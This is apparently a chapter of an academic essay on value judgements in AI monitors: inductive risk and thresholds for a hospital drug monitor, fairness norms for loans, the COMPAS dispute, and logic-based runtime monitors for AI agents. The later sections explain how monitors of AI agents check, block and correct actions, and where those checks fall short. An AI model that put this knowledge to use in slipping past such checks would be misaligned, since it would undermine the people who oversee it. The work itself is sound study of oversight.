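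His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a pet monkey. A probability that is high enough for the monkey may be too low for the child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, one of the two gets the wrong advice. Using the strictest standard for everybody doesn't help, because that standard is too strict for every less dangerous use. If the scientist just reports the probability, both can make their own decision.

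A monitor built on Jeffrey's principle would report scores and raise no flags. The hospital could then set a different threshold for each use of the score, which a single flag would not allow. Suppose it wants to block some recommendations automatically and list others for a monthly audit. A wrongful block leaves a patient in pain, so the hospital might consider a missed violation only twice as bad, which gives a threshold of one third. A needless entry in the audit wastes a few minutes. If a missed violation is 50 times as bad as that, the threshold for the audit is about 0.02. A recommendation that scores 0.2 would therefore go through to the patient and also appear on the audit list.

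However, a hospital buys a monitor so that its doctors don't have to look at 1,000 recommendations, and giving them 1,000 scores instead is hardly an improvement. Someone has to decide which scores justify paging a doctor. Jeffrey knew that people must often act in an all-or-nothing way on a partial belief. A gambler can adjust a bet to suit his confidence, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way" if the ice breaks. Paging is also all-or-nothing, since a doctor is either paged or not. Reporting scores therefore moves the value judgement from the monitor to whoever programs the pager. Jeffrey wanted this, but somebody competent still has to make the judgement.

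A related reply separates accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. The survey article *Inductive Risk* credits this reply to Isaac Levi, who published it in the early 1960s. The distinction fits monitors rather well. With a threshold of 0.1, a monitor flags a recommendation that scores 0.2, although the recommendation is probably fine. The flag is a request to check, and nobody who understands the system would conclude from it that the AI system had broken the rule. On Levi's view, the engineer can keep her beliefs about the patient free of values while admitting that the decision to send the request depends on values.

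### Where the probability comes from

Rudner anticipated the first of these replies. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. The evidence for that hypothesis is also incomplete, so the scientist must again decide whether it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job, even when they are about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like science as we know it, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability attached.

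Schurz thinks the regress stops almost at once. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that the risk of an error lies between 4% and 6%. She can base the decision on the expected value of 5%, or she can use the two limits and accept that they will sometimes leave the decision open. Further doubts about the 95% make no practical difference. The threshold calculation supports the first option because expected losses are linear in p. If the engineer thinks 4% and 6% equally likely, she should act as if she were certain of 5%.

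This works for doubts that the engineer has already turned into numbers, but it helps less when the number depends on a choice she made. Suppose the kidney monitor estimates a patient's current kidney function from old records. With two years of records it gives the patient a p of 0.08, and with only the last year's records a p of 0.20. If the threshold is 0.1, the choice of records determines whether the monitor flags the patient. She could average the two estimates, but then she has to decide how much weight each deserves.

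Heather Douglas made choices of this sort central to the debate. Her paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) argues that scientists run inductive risks when they choose a method and when they describe and interpret their data, before anyone accepts or rejects a final hypothesis. She holds that scientists ought to take into account any harm to people that an error at these points could cause. Her main examples are experiments that tested whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals.

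In these experiments, researchers compare the cancer rate of exposed animals with that of a control group. They first have to choose a significance level. For any given test, a stricter level produces fewer false positives, which would lead to needless regulation of industry, but more false negatives, which would leave people exposed to a harmful chemical. The researchers must also decide how to classify lesions that may or may not be cancerous, and then choose between a model in which any dose adds some risk and one in which small doses are harmless. A regulator who receives the final result can't weigh the risks the researchers took in reaching it, because usually nobody has told the regulator about them.

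Following Hempel, Douglas holds that wanting a hypothesis to be true does nothing to support it, and that values matter only indirectly, through the consequences of error. In the hospital, fear of kidney damage would be a good reason to flag at a lower probability, but not to report a higher one. An engineer who rounds the scores up "to be on the safe side" is treating that fear as evidence, and a doctor who then applies a cautious threshold will unknowingly allow for the same risk twice.

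Schurz replies that the errors made along the way add up to the overall risk of the final hypothesis, and that decision-makers need to know only this overall risk. He would mark borderline lesions as such, leave them out of the calculation, and use further experiments to settle the shape of the dose curve. A larger sample can also reduce both kinds of error together. In one of his examples, where cancer rates differ by 15 percentage points, increasing each group from 100 animals to 2,000 reduces both error rates to far below 0.01%. Douglas accepts that a better test can reduce both kinds of error.

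Collecting more data is a better way to settle borderline cases in a laboratory than on a hospital ward, where the monitor has to assess each recommendation as it arrives and a new blood test takes hours. Leaving out the borderline cases isn't obviously neutral. If the exposed animals in a toxicology study have more borderline lesions than the unexposed ones, dropping those lesions from the analysis makes the chemical look safer than it may be.

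### Betz's hedged claims

In *In defence of the value free ideal*, Gregor Betz (2013) argues that scientists can avoid the value judgement even without having a probability. He grants that choosing between plain statements under uncertainty ("dioxins cause cancer" or "they do not") requires decisions that the evidence does not determine, but he denies that scientists must choose between such statements. They can work with several readings of an ambiguous slide, run several models, vary the significance level and report the whole range of results. They can say that the evidence does not rule out a claim, or that a claim follows *if* one accepts certain error rates.

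Betz takes the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors as a model. It distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists hardly understand a process and should say only that they hardly understand it. In higher states, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and in the highest, a full probability distribution. Authors are supposed to claim as much as their state of knowledge supports and no more.

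Douglas objected that even a statement of uncertainty might be wrong, and that someone must judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which everyone relies on without weighing the consequences of error. An admission of ignorance is itself well supported by the evidence. Betz does not claim that scientists always have the time or resources to find every uncertainty, and he treats value-freedom as an ideal to approach.

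His reason is that elected institutions, rather than a few experts, should choose a society's goals. Nyrup and colleagues made a similar democratic argument about public services. Douglas draws a different conclusion from the authority of experts. She argues that because people act on what scientists affirm, scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong.

The 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 people, tests both views. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to prison for giving the all-clear. Schurz reports that the scientists said they had only described the tremors as within the normal range, and that the revised 2014 judgment acquitted them and convicted only the official, who had passed an "all-clear" to the media. He thinks the experts should have stated the risk and left people to decide, since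 a mother with small children and a farmer with livestock may reasonably decide differently. That seems right about the residents of L'Aquila, but the case also illustrates Douglas's worry, because the scientists' careful statement had become a plain all-clear by the time it reached the public.

A monitor could hedge by reporting that the patient's last blood test is nine weeks old and that p lies between 0.05 and 0.35, depending on which records one trusts. If the hospital's threshold for blocking the drug is 0.5, the range is good enough, because every estimate falls below the threshold. If the threshold for paging a doctor is 0.1, the range doesn't settle whether to page. The hospital could decide to page whenever the top of the range exceeds the threshold. This resembles the "minimax" rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed minimising the worst possible risk when no probabilities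 are available. Jeffrey called that rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", though he allowed that a person would do well to follow it in some situations. Deciding whether this is one of those situations is again a value judgement.

So hedging protects the report from hidden values, but it does not determine when to interrupt a doctor. *To hedge or not to hedge* argues for hedging only when the plain claim would depend on standards of evaluation that are not widely shared. On that principle, the engineer need not hedge her arithmetic, but she should hedge an estimate that rests on a contestable view about how far to trust old blood tests.

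The philosophical dispute is still open. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's reply using newer theories of rational belief. For monitors, the two sides are closer than they sound, because both accept that somebody has to weigh the errors before anyone acts. They disagree about whether the probability can be kept free of value judgements until then.

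### When the costs are already in the score

Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg extended the argument from inductive risk to climate models, where different ways of simplifying the same physics can produce different risks of error. Biddle later applied it to programs that predict whether offenders will reoffend. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) examines programs that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. Most monitors also sort cases into two classes.

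Developers train such a program by having it reduce a "loss", a number calculated from its mistakes on a set of examples. They have to decide how much each kind of mistake adds to the loss. They cannot work this out from the examples, because a patient's record contains no information about how much worse it is to overlook a cancer than to frighten a healthy person. Karaca concludes that developers must make social value judgements when they build the program, and separates these from the judgements of the people who later decide whether to use it, who may have quite different values.

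A calculation shows why this is a problem for Jeffrey. Suppose the developers of the kidney monitor care a great deal about missed violations, so they count each true violation in the training data nine times. With a common type of loss, and a model flexible enough to fit the data well, this multiplies the odds in every score by nine. A recommendation with a true probability of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, but its score now has odds of 9 to 4, which is a probability of about 0.69. If the hospital uses a threshold of 0.5, it flags the same recommendations as a threshold of 0.1 on the true probabilities would.

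But suppose the drug committee has read Jeffrey. It believes that the scores are plain probabilities, decides that a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and sets the threshold at 0.1. The monitor will then flag every recommendation with a true probability of violation above 1/82, or about 1.2%. The committee meant to give a missed violation nine times the weight of a false alarm, but has given it 81 times the weight. The ward gets many false alarms, even though nobody made an unreasonable value judgement.

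Engineers can avoid this mistake by training the model without weights, or by correcting the scores afterwards until about 20% of the cases that score 0.2 really are violations. They call this calibration. It answers much of the objection, but not all of it, because a score can be calibrated on average and still depend on debatable choices in individual cases. The model with two years of records and the model with one year might both be calibrated but disagree about the same patient.

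How far such choices involve values is disputed. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, draws on feminist philosophy of science to argue that values enter through a program's design as well as through the data that go into it and the decisions that come out of it. Part of her case is that the data never determine one correct way to generalise from past cases to new ones. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, considers some of the arguments from this gap to values too quick, because designers can also have purely epistemic reasons (reasons to do with getting at the truth) for preferring one method. He still agrees that design involves values, because acting on those reasons inevitably brings in other value judgements.

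Sterkenburg cautions that an engineer does not make a moral judgement merely by choosing, from several models that fit the old data, the one that predicts new cases better. However, deciding to stop improving the model because it is "good enough" for kidney patients is a moral judgement, and in a real project she always has to stop somewhere.

### Fixing the costs outside the monitor

Onnes could accept nearly all of this and still treat the threshold as part of the prescription. People outside the monitor would then set the rule and also decide how bad a missed violation is relative to a false alarm. The flag would take Schurz's conditional form: "If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this recommendation needs checking."

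The drug committee can decide how many needless calls to a doctor would be as bad as one patient receiving the forbidden drug, and an engineer can calculate the threshold from its answer. If the answer is n, the threshold is 1/(1 + n), so an answer of nine gives a threshold of 0.1. The committee's members may disagree, but they will be disagreeing about patients and doctors, which they know about.

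The committee may want separate ratios for different patients, because a false alarm is worse for a patient who can't take any other painkiller than for one who has three alternatives. It may also find that the hundredth call of the night is worse than the first, because by then the staff have stopped picking up the phone. The formula doesn't account for this, since it treats each recommendation separately. Some members may refuse to trade injuries against phone calls at all, perhaps because they regard the rule as a patient's right. A monitor that never knowingly lets a possible violation through would need a threshold of zero, and it would flag every patient whose kidneys might conceivably be failing.

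A prescription that did all this might read as follows:

> Do not recommend this painkiller to patients with a filtration rate below 30. Call the doctor when the probability of a breach exceeds 10%, since we consider one missed breach as bad as nine needless calls. Estimate the probability from blood tests of the past year, and check every three months that the estimates match later test results. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 10%, order a new blood test.

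Most people would call the first sentence the rule. The others specify the threshold, the evidence and what to do in case of doubt, so the engineer no longer decides how much nuisance is acceptable to protect a kidney, and the verdict follows deductively from her estimate.

The word "reasonable" still leaves her some discretion, as do the many small decisions that no committee will discuss. Betz's method of varying the assumptions suggests how she can decide when to consult the committee. The engineer can rerun the monitor on last year's recommendations with a different model or different records, and count how many flags change. If none do, the choice made no difference to those patients and she doesn't need to report it. If 30 flags change, she should take those cases to the committee.

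## Turning fairness into something a monitor can check

The drug committee could write its rule as a number because hospitals already measure kidney function. A bank that wants fair loan decisions has no such measurement, so its staff must first decide what to count. Two people who both care about fairness may count different things and reach opposite verdicts on the same decisions.

### The Glass-Box proposal

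Onnes left open what "fair" would entail for a bank. Three years earlier, *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) had proposed a method for working this out. Outsiders often can't look inside an AI system, perhaps because it is too complicated to explain or its maker wants to protect a trade secret. The method therefore puts a "glass box" around the system, a set of explicit limits on its inputs and outputs. As long as they stay within these limits, people may say that the system adheres to a value in a particular context.

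In the first stage, interpretation, people turn a value into norms and the norms into requirements on inputs and outputs. The link between a value and a norm takes the form "X counts as Y in context C", which goes back to the philosopher John Searle. For example, a bank and its customers might agree that disclosing only what the tax agency already knows counts as respecting privacy in a mortgage application. The bank must then enter no other personal data into the system. Software can check this requirement without representing what privacy is or why people want it.

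In the second stage, observation, the monitor checks only these requirements. If the system meets them, people can trace the requirements back through the norms and report which values the system has adhered to, and in which context. Aler Tubella and colleagues want a machine to be able to check each requirement quickly and with little computation at any moment, which excludes some sensible norms. For example, a bank could train a neural network on its past decisions so that it tends to treat similar cases alike, but checking that no decision differs from those in similar cases by more than a certain percentage would be much harder.

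Observation is a deductive check in the sense used so far. The value judgements are supposed to happen during interpretation, and even a simple mortgage case requires several.

### Two norms for a mortgage

The researchers begin by asking to whom the decision should be fair. It could be fair between the bank and the customer, so that the bank doesn't run a high risk of losing its money and people who can afford a mortgage get one. It could be fair between customers, or fair over time, in that the bank doesn't change its policy drastically from one day to the next. Two possible norms concern the bank and the customer:

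- The bank should grant a mortgage of less than 70% of the property's execution value, the price it would fetch if the bank had to sell it. The bank could then recover its money after costs.
- The bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income, because the customer can afford it.

Each norm limits only refusals. The bank may still lend to a rich customer whose payments come to 40% of her income, since she will have plenty left.

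Suppose a nurse earns $4,000 a month and wants to borrow $170,000 for a flat with an execution value of $200,000. Her payments would be $1,000 a month, or 25% of her income, so the 30% norm requires the bank to lend. The loan is 85% of the flat's execution value, so the 70% norm does not. A refusal would therefore pass the 70% norm but break the 30% norm.

Whether the refusal is unfair depends on how the bank combines the norms. The bank has treated the nurse unfairly if meeting *either* condition entitles a customer to a mortgage, but not if customers must meet *both*. The choice might change only a single word in the software, but Aler Tubella and colleagues rightly treat it as part of interpreting the value, because "either" makes the bank carry the risk of a loss and "both" denies the nurse a flat she can afford.

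A second value, privacy, can interfere with the first. The researchers imagine a couple who are expecting a child and plan to work part-time, which will reduce their income by 25%. If they earn $4,000 together and ask for the nurse's mortgage, their payments will rise from 25% to 33% of their income. The 30% norm applies to expected income, so the bank may refuse them if all the facts are considered. But the privacy norm entitles them to tell the bank only what they tell the tax agency, which doesn't include the pregnancy. The monitor will therefore flag a refusal that the affordability norm would have allowed on the full facts. The researchers present the privacy norm as a compromise between the two values and accept that people may dispute it.

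### Who counts as a similar customer

Fairness between customers requires the bank to treat similar people alike, so someone has to define "similar". In the example, two customers are similar if they are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes differ by at most $100 and their loans by at most $5,000. They should then get the same decision.

Aler Tubella and colleagues say that bias comes in here, because the criteria for similarity can greatly affect the decisions. They ask whether the bank should look at a customer's income for the next year or for the next ten. Using ten years favours people with permanent jobs. The nurse has a permanent contract, while a researcher of the same age also earns $4,000 a month but has a contract that ends in two years. Over one year their incomes are identical, so the monitor flags the bank if it lends to the nurse and refuses the researcher.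 Over ten years the nurse can expect $480,000 and the researcher can count on only $96,000, so they no longer count as similar and the bank can refuse every such researcher without being flagged.

Neither definition mentions sex or ethnic origin. But if temporary contracts are more common in one ethnic group, the ten-year definition lets the bank turn down customers from that group more often. The monitor's verdicts would all be correct under the norm, but it can't detect this disparity because the definition determines which customers it compares.

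Even numbers that look harmless have consequences that a committee might not foresee. If a customer of 34 and one of 35 fall into different age brackets, the monitor never compares them. Incomes cause a worse problem. Imagine 21 customers in the same age bracket who all want the nurse's mortgage. The first earns $2,000 a month, the next $2,100, and so on up to $4,000. The 30% norm requires the bank to lend to everyone who earns $3,400 or more. The customer on $3,300 is similar to the one on $3,400, so she must get the same decision. The customer on $3,200 is similar to her, so he must get it too, and so on down to the customer on $2,000, who would spend half his income on the mortgage. The bank can avoid a flag only by lending to all 21.

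Aler Tubella and colleagues offered their figures only as an illustration, and a bank could fix the norm, for example by letting interest rates rise gradually as incomes fall. But a committee could easily approve the original wording, since each part sounds reasonable.

### COMPAS: one set of scores, two verdicts

A dispute over risk scores in the American courts was about how to measure fairness between groups. The company Northpointe sold a program, COMPAS, that scored defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The journalists checked who was arrested again within two years, and counted every score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

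COMPAS is the AI system in this dispute, and the journalists and the company did the monitoring. A false positive here is thus a mistake by COMPAS, a higher-risk label for someone with no new arrest. The journalists' counts give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
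| Low-risk label among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among people with a higher-risk label (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who had no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to be labelled low risk. It concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

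Northpointe considered COMPAS unbiased by the measure in the last row. A higher-risk label was right about equally often for both groups, so a judge could take it to mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Both sides' conclusions follow from the same counts, so neither had to dispute the other's arithmetic.

### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this conflict was no accident. Suppose there are two groups of 1,200 people each, and half of the first group and 40% of the second will reoffend. In both groups, a score misses 30% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it labels higher risk reoffend.

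In the first group, 600 people reoffend and the score labels 420 of them higher risk. These 420 are 60% of everyone with the label, so 700 people have it and 280 of them are false positives, about 47% of the 600 people who do not reoffend. In the second group, 480 people reoffend and 336 of them get the label. These 336 are also 60% of everyone with the label, so 560 people have it and 224 of them are false positives, about 31% of the 720 people who do not reoffend. The score has the same predictive value and misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, but it wrongly labels a much larger share of non-reoffenders in the first.

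Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label. The formula follows the steps of the example. Reoffenders with a higher-risk label make up a share p · (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying these two numbers gives the false positives as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share that doesn't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

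If two groups have different base rates, a score that mislabels any harmless people will have a different positive predictive value, false positive rate or false negative rate for each group. A better program could make fewer of these errors, but it would have to eliminate them to make all three measures equal.

However, the different base rates in the formula account for only part of the gap in false positives. If COMPAS had missed 28% of white reoffenders, the same share as for black reoffenders, and had kept the same predictive value, the white false positive rate would have been about 32% instead of 23%. The rest of the gap corresponds to COMPAS having missed nearly half of the white reoffenders.

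*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that are probabilities. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, so that 0.6 means a 60% risk in both; people who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups; and people who will reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. For them to hold even approximately, the score must be close to perfect or the rates close to equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the program with a panel of judges would not avoid the problem.

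### Choosing between the measures

Both sides have good reasons for their measures. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if a score of 0.6 meant a higher risk for one group than for the other, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. But harmless people in one group have done nothing to warrant higher scores than harmless people in the other. ProPublica drew a similar contrast in its reply to Northpointe, between the judges who use the scores and the defendants whom COMPAS wrongly classifies as future criminals.

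What the label leads to also matters. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives the minimum sentence to everyone with a low-risk label and the maximum to everyone with a higher-risk label. Among people who will not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by

(maximum − minimum) · (FPR of one group − FPR of the other)

If the label added 12 months, black defendants who did not reoffend would get about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts, based on the Broward County figures (12 × 0.214). The false positive rate would then be hard to ignore. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of prison. If the label brings a place in a treatment programme, the people with most to complain about are the reoffenders who didn't get a place, and the false negative rate seems more important.

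A monitor can calculate all of these figures and report that COMPAS violates the norm of equal false positive rates and roughly satisfies the norm of equal predictive value. Both reports are conditional verdicts of the kind that Schurz defends. But if the court wants one flag that means "unfair", someone has to choose a norm. The arrest records don't determine which norm to choose, and a larger sample would only make each figure more precise. Requiring strict equality on every measure wouldn't help either, because the monitor would then flag any imperfect score whenever the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a definition, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

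The people who choose can still use statistics to work out the consequences of each option. Chouldechova calculated that if a court lowered the false positive rate for black defendants to that of white defendants while keeping predictive values equal, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ a little. A court could do this by setting a different cut-off for each group, though a defendant whose label depended on his race might well consider that unfair.

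Choosing a measure also leaves smaller decisions open. In its defence, Northpointe treats 63% and 59% as roughly the same, but a monitor would need a set limit on how large a difference is acceptable. Someone could also ignore reoffending and compare how often each group gets the higher-risk label, much as the impact ratio in New York City's hiring-tool law compares selection rates. By the journalists' counts, 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants got that label. Chouldechova finds equality on this measure hard to justify for predicting crime, though she accepts that it can suit hiring or university admissions.

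The journalists counted new arrests because they could not observe new crimes. Chouldechova warns that many offenders are never identified, and cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from the other, every figure in the table may be misleading. The journalists also made a mistake in building their two-year sample. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), it inflated the overall reoffending rate, which was 45.1% in their data and 36.2% after a correction. The mistake affected the predictive values but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates. A monitor that checked Northpointe's preferred measure would therefore have been more affected by it than one that checked ProPublica's.

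### What a written interpretation is worth

The Glass-Box method's main benefit is that people can see these choices and argue about them. The nurse can find out that the bank requires both conditions, and the researcher can object to the ten-year definition of income. The bank can also run the monitor under several interpretations of fairness and count how many decisions change from fair to unfair. Because the method uses only inputs and outputs, it can apply the same norms to a neural network and to a simple rule-based program, so a regulator could compare two banks that use different systems.

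But a written interpretation can make a bad norm more convincing. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, describes this danger for a different design, also called Glassbox, that puts a Bayesian network between a language model and an official decision. Experts encode the legal conditions in the network, the language model looks for the relevant facts in a person's file, and the network calculates the result.

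In one hypothetical application for a state benefit, the language model labels the applicant as unemployed but also finds signs of a regular income. The network detects the contradiction and sends the model back to check evidence such as bank statements. Eventually it gives an 87% probability that the applicant is eligible, with a trace that lists each condition and the evidence for it. An applicant who disagrees with the result can challenge a single item, such as her contribution record.

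If the experts have encoded the law wrongly, the error "propagates silently", as Leonelli puts it, and the traces will be coherent but the results wrong. Leonelli argues that people may also trust such a trace more than a bare answer from a language model, because it looks like careful reasoning. The argument has not been tested on officials or applicants, but it is easy to imagine this happening in a bank. If the bank defines similar customers by their ten-year income, its monitor could report perfect fairness every year. A director who reads these reports has less reason to ask about the refused researchers than a director with no monitor.

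Leonelli also argues that an explicit structure makes such errors easier to find and correct, if somebody looks for them. In the bank example, the people most likely to notice the problem are the refused researchers, who have probably never seen the definition. Reading "we compare your income over the next ten years" in the refusal letter would help them more than knowing that an auditor could inspect the norms.

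### Checking the translation itself

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process by which engineers can find some mistakes in a set of norms before anyone uses it. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers, users and others start with a principle and look for a proxy, a concrete stand-in for it. They then write a rule about the proxy in a restricted language that a program can translate into formal logic.

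Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The principle is respect for the person's autonomy, and the proxy is consent. Under the resulting rule, when the robot finds the person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes unless the person doesn't agree, in which case it must not call.

Under this rule, the robot would never call for help for someone who had fallen and stopped responding, because an unconscious person can't agree to anything. A program that checks the whole set of rules can find this problem. The repaired rule blocks the call only if the person is responsive and refuses, so the robot also needs a way to tell whether the person is responsive. Another check found that the ban on calling could stop the robot from reporting a fire, so the team shortened the ban to one minute.

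This answers part of Leonelli's worry, since the program found the error before the robot could act on it. But the rule would have passed if people hadn't also written down that the robot must be able to get help for an unresponsive person. The bank's chain of 21 customers would be found in the same way, provided someone had first written that the bank need not lend to people who can't afford the payments.

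No such check can establish whether consent is a good proxy for autonomy. The robot's user has a cognitive impairment, and a confused man with a broken hip may say that he is fine. Under the repaired rule, the robot must respect his answer for a minute. Whether that is too long or too short depends on how much his refusal of help should count against the danger he is in, and a program can't find a contradiction in either judgment.

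Calinescu and colleagues list conflicts between values and differing interpretations of the same value as open problems. There is also no agreed way to tell when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient. If the people involved can't agree on the requirements, the researchers would rather cancel the project, and they consider that a good outcome.

### Vague values

Some of these disagreements come from vagueness. Some pairs of customers are clearly similar and others clearly aren't, but nobody can say exactly how large a gap in income makes two customers dissimilar. Philosophers have long discussed the same puzzle about when a heap of sand stops being a heap as you remove the grains one at a time.

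Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve this kind of vagueness in the design of AI systems. They describe three philosophical views of it, and each would give the bank different advice:

- *Epistemicism* holds that there is an exact boundary, even if we don't know where it is. The bank should then study its customers' preferences and choices to get closer to it.
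- *Ontic incomparabilism* denies that the world contains such a boundary, so complete knowledge would not reveal one. Any definition will favour some people over others, and those who lose by it may reasonably refuse to be classified in this way.
- *Semantic indeterminism* makes the boundary a matter of how a community uses the word. Bankers and tenants may use "similar" differently without either being mistaken, and the bank would need to know whose usage it is adopting.

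Dobbe and colleagues think that each view captures only part of the problem. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a "hard choice", in which two options matter about equally but are so different in kind that they are not exactly equal and neither is better. The choice between equal predictive values and equal false positive rates may be a hard choice. In such cases, they want the affected people to deliberate about the design and to be able to reject it or decide that nobody should build the system.

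Some boundaries are not arbitrary. A definition that treated a $5,000 loan and a $5 million loan as similar would be wrong on any of the three views. The bank could therefore give its monitor several reasonable definitions of "similar" instead of one. If two customers are similar on all of them and get different decisions, the monitor flags the pair. If they are similar only on some, it passes the pair to a person. The nurse's and the researcher's applications would then go to a loan officer, who would have to explain why a temporary contract should count. This takes staff time, and someone still has to decide which definitions are reasonable, but the bank no longer has to claim to know exactly where similarity ends.

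Dobbe and colleagues also want developers to make room for dissent, by which they mean feedback that challenges the specification itself. An ordinary monitoring log records only whether the bank followed its definition of similar customers, so it would not include a complaint from the researcher that the definition is unfair. The bank would need a separate channel for such complaints, and someone with the authority to change the norm in response.

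## Formal logic checks on answers and actions

Some rules need less interpretation than fairness does. An online shop may require, for example, that refunds for cancelled orders go only to the original payment source. Once the shop has written this rule in formal logic, a program can check from an order's record whether a refund breaks it. Such monitors come closest to pure deduction. In 2026 several research groups described monitors like this for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, for instance by cancelling orders or sending reports. Some of these monitors come with computer-checked proofs. How relevant those proofs are to neutrality depends on which parts of the monitoring they cover.

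### Verdicts from a record of events

Computer scientists call the general method runtime verification. A monitor reads the events of one run of a system and checks them against a formal specification. Rules for agents often concern the order of events, which temporal logic can express. Its operators include ONCE (something happened earlier), PREVIOUS (it happened one step earlier) and SINCE (one thing has held continuously since another happened). A shop can use them to require that the agent has looked up an order before cancelling it, or that the customer has stayed logged in since entering her password.

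The monitor has only the events so far, so it needs three verdicts: satisfied, violated and undecided. Suppose the agent must never cancel an order that has shipped. One such cancellation violates the rule permanently, but until then the rule is undecided, because the agent might still break it. Now suppose the agent must send a receipt at some point. Sending the receipt satisfies this rule, and no finite record can violate it, because the agent might still send the receipt later.

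*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a soft rule. If the rule only means "respond at some point", a monitor can never flag a violation. If it means more than that, it is neither true nor false until someone sets a time limit. A reply after eleven minutes breaks a ten-minute limit but not a thirty-minute one, and choosing between those limits means weighing customers' time against the cost of faster service. Once someone has also decided whether an automatic "we have received your message" counts as a response, the monitor only has to measure the response time.

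Many monitors for agents check, before an action takes place, whether adding it to the record so far would break the rule. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that attempts and completed actions need separate treatment. If the shop forbids even *requesting* a wrong refund, one blocked request leaves the rule permanently violated, and a monitor that blocks whenever the rule is violated will refuse every later refund, including correct ones. If the shop forbids only *making* a wrong refund, the monitor can block the request and continue. Most shops would want the second, more forgiving version, but the English wording of the rule fits both.

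### The refund rule, step by step

The refund rule comes from τ²-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers under written company policies. Bhat and colleagues use it to show how their system, interwhen, turns a policy into checks. For example, a customer who paid for a $60 lamp by credit card might ask the agent to cancel the order and put the money on a gift card.

1. *The prose.* The shop's policy allows credit for a cancelled order to go only to the original payment source.
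2. *The translation.* Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the policy and writes a small program for each rule. For this rule, the program tests whether refund_target = payment_source.
3. *The trigger.* The model also lists which events should start which check. Here it is the agent's call to the tool that cancels orders, and the monitor holds the call until it has a verdict.
4. *The facts.* The order number and the refund target are in the call itself. The payment source has to come from earlier in the record, perhaps from the order details that the agent looked up, and a language model finds it there.
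5. *The verdict.* A gift card is not the credit card, so the call violates the rule. A refund to the credit card would satisfy it. If the agent never looked up how the customer paid, the verdict is "unknown".
6. *The response.* The monitor tells the agent what was wrong, and the agent can try again. After five failed corrections, the system gives up on the task.

The fifth step is a deductive check, but the second and third are less clear-cut. Suppose the customer paid $40 with a gift card and $20 by credit card. The test has room for only one payment source, so it can't express the correct refund. A formula in temporal logic does better in one respect:

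refund(order, target) → ONCE paid(order, target)

It requires the refund to go to an account that the customer has at some point used to pay for the order, so it accepts either card. But it would also let the agent refund the whole $60 to the credit card, which the shop needs to stop if it wants to prevent people from turning gift cards into cash.

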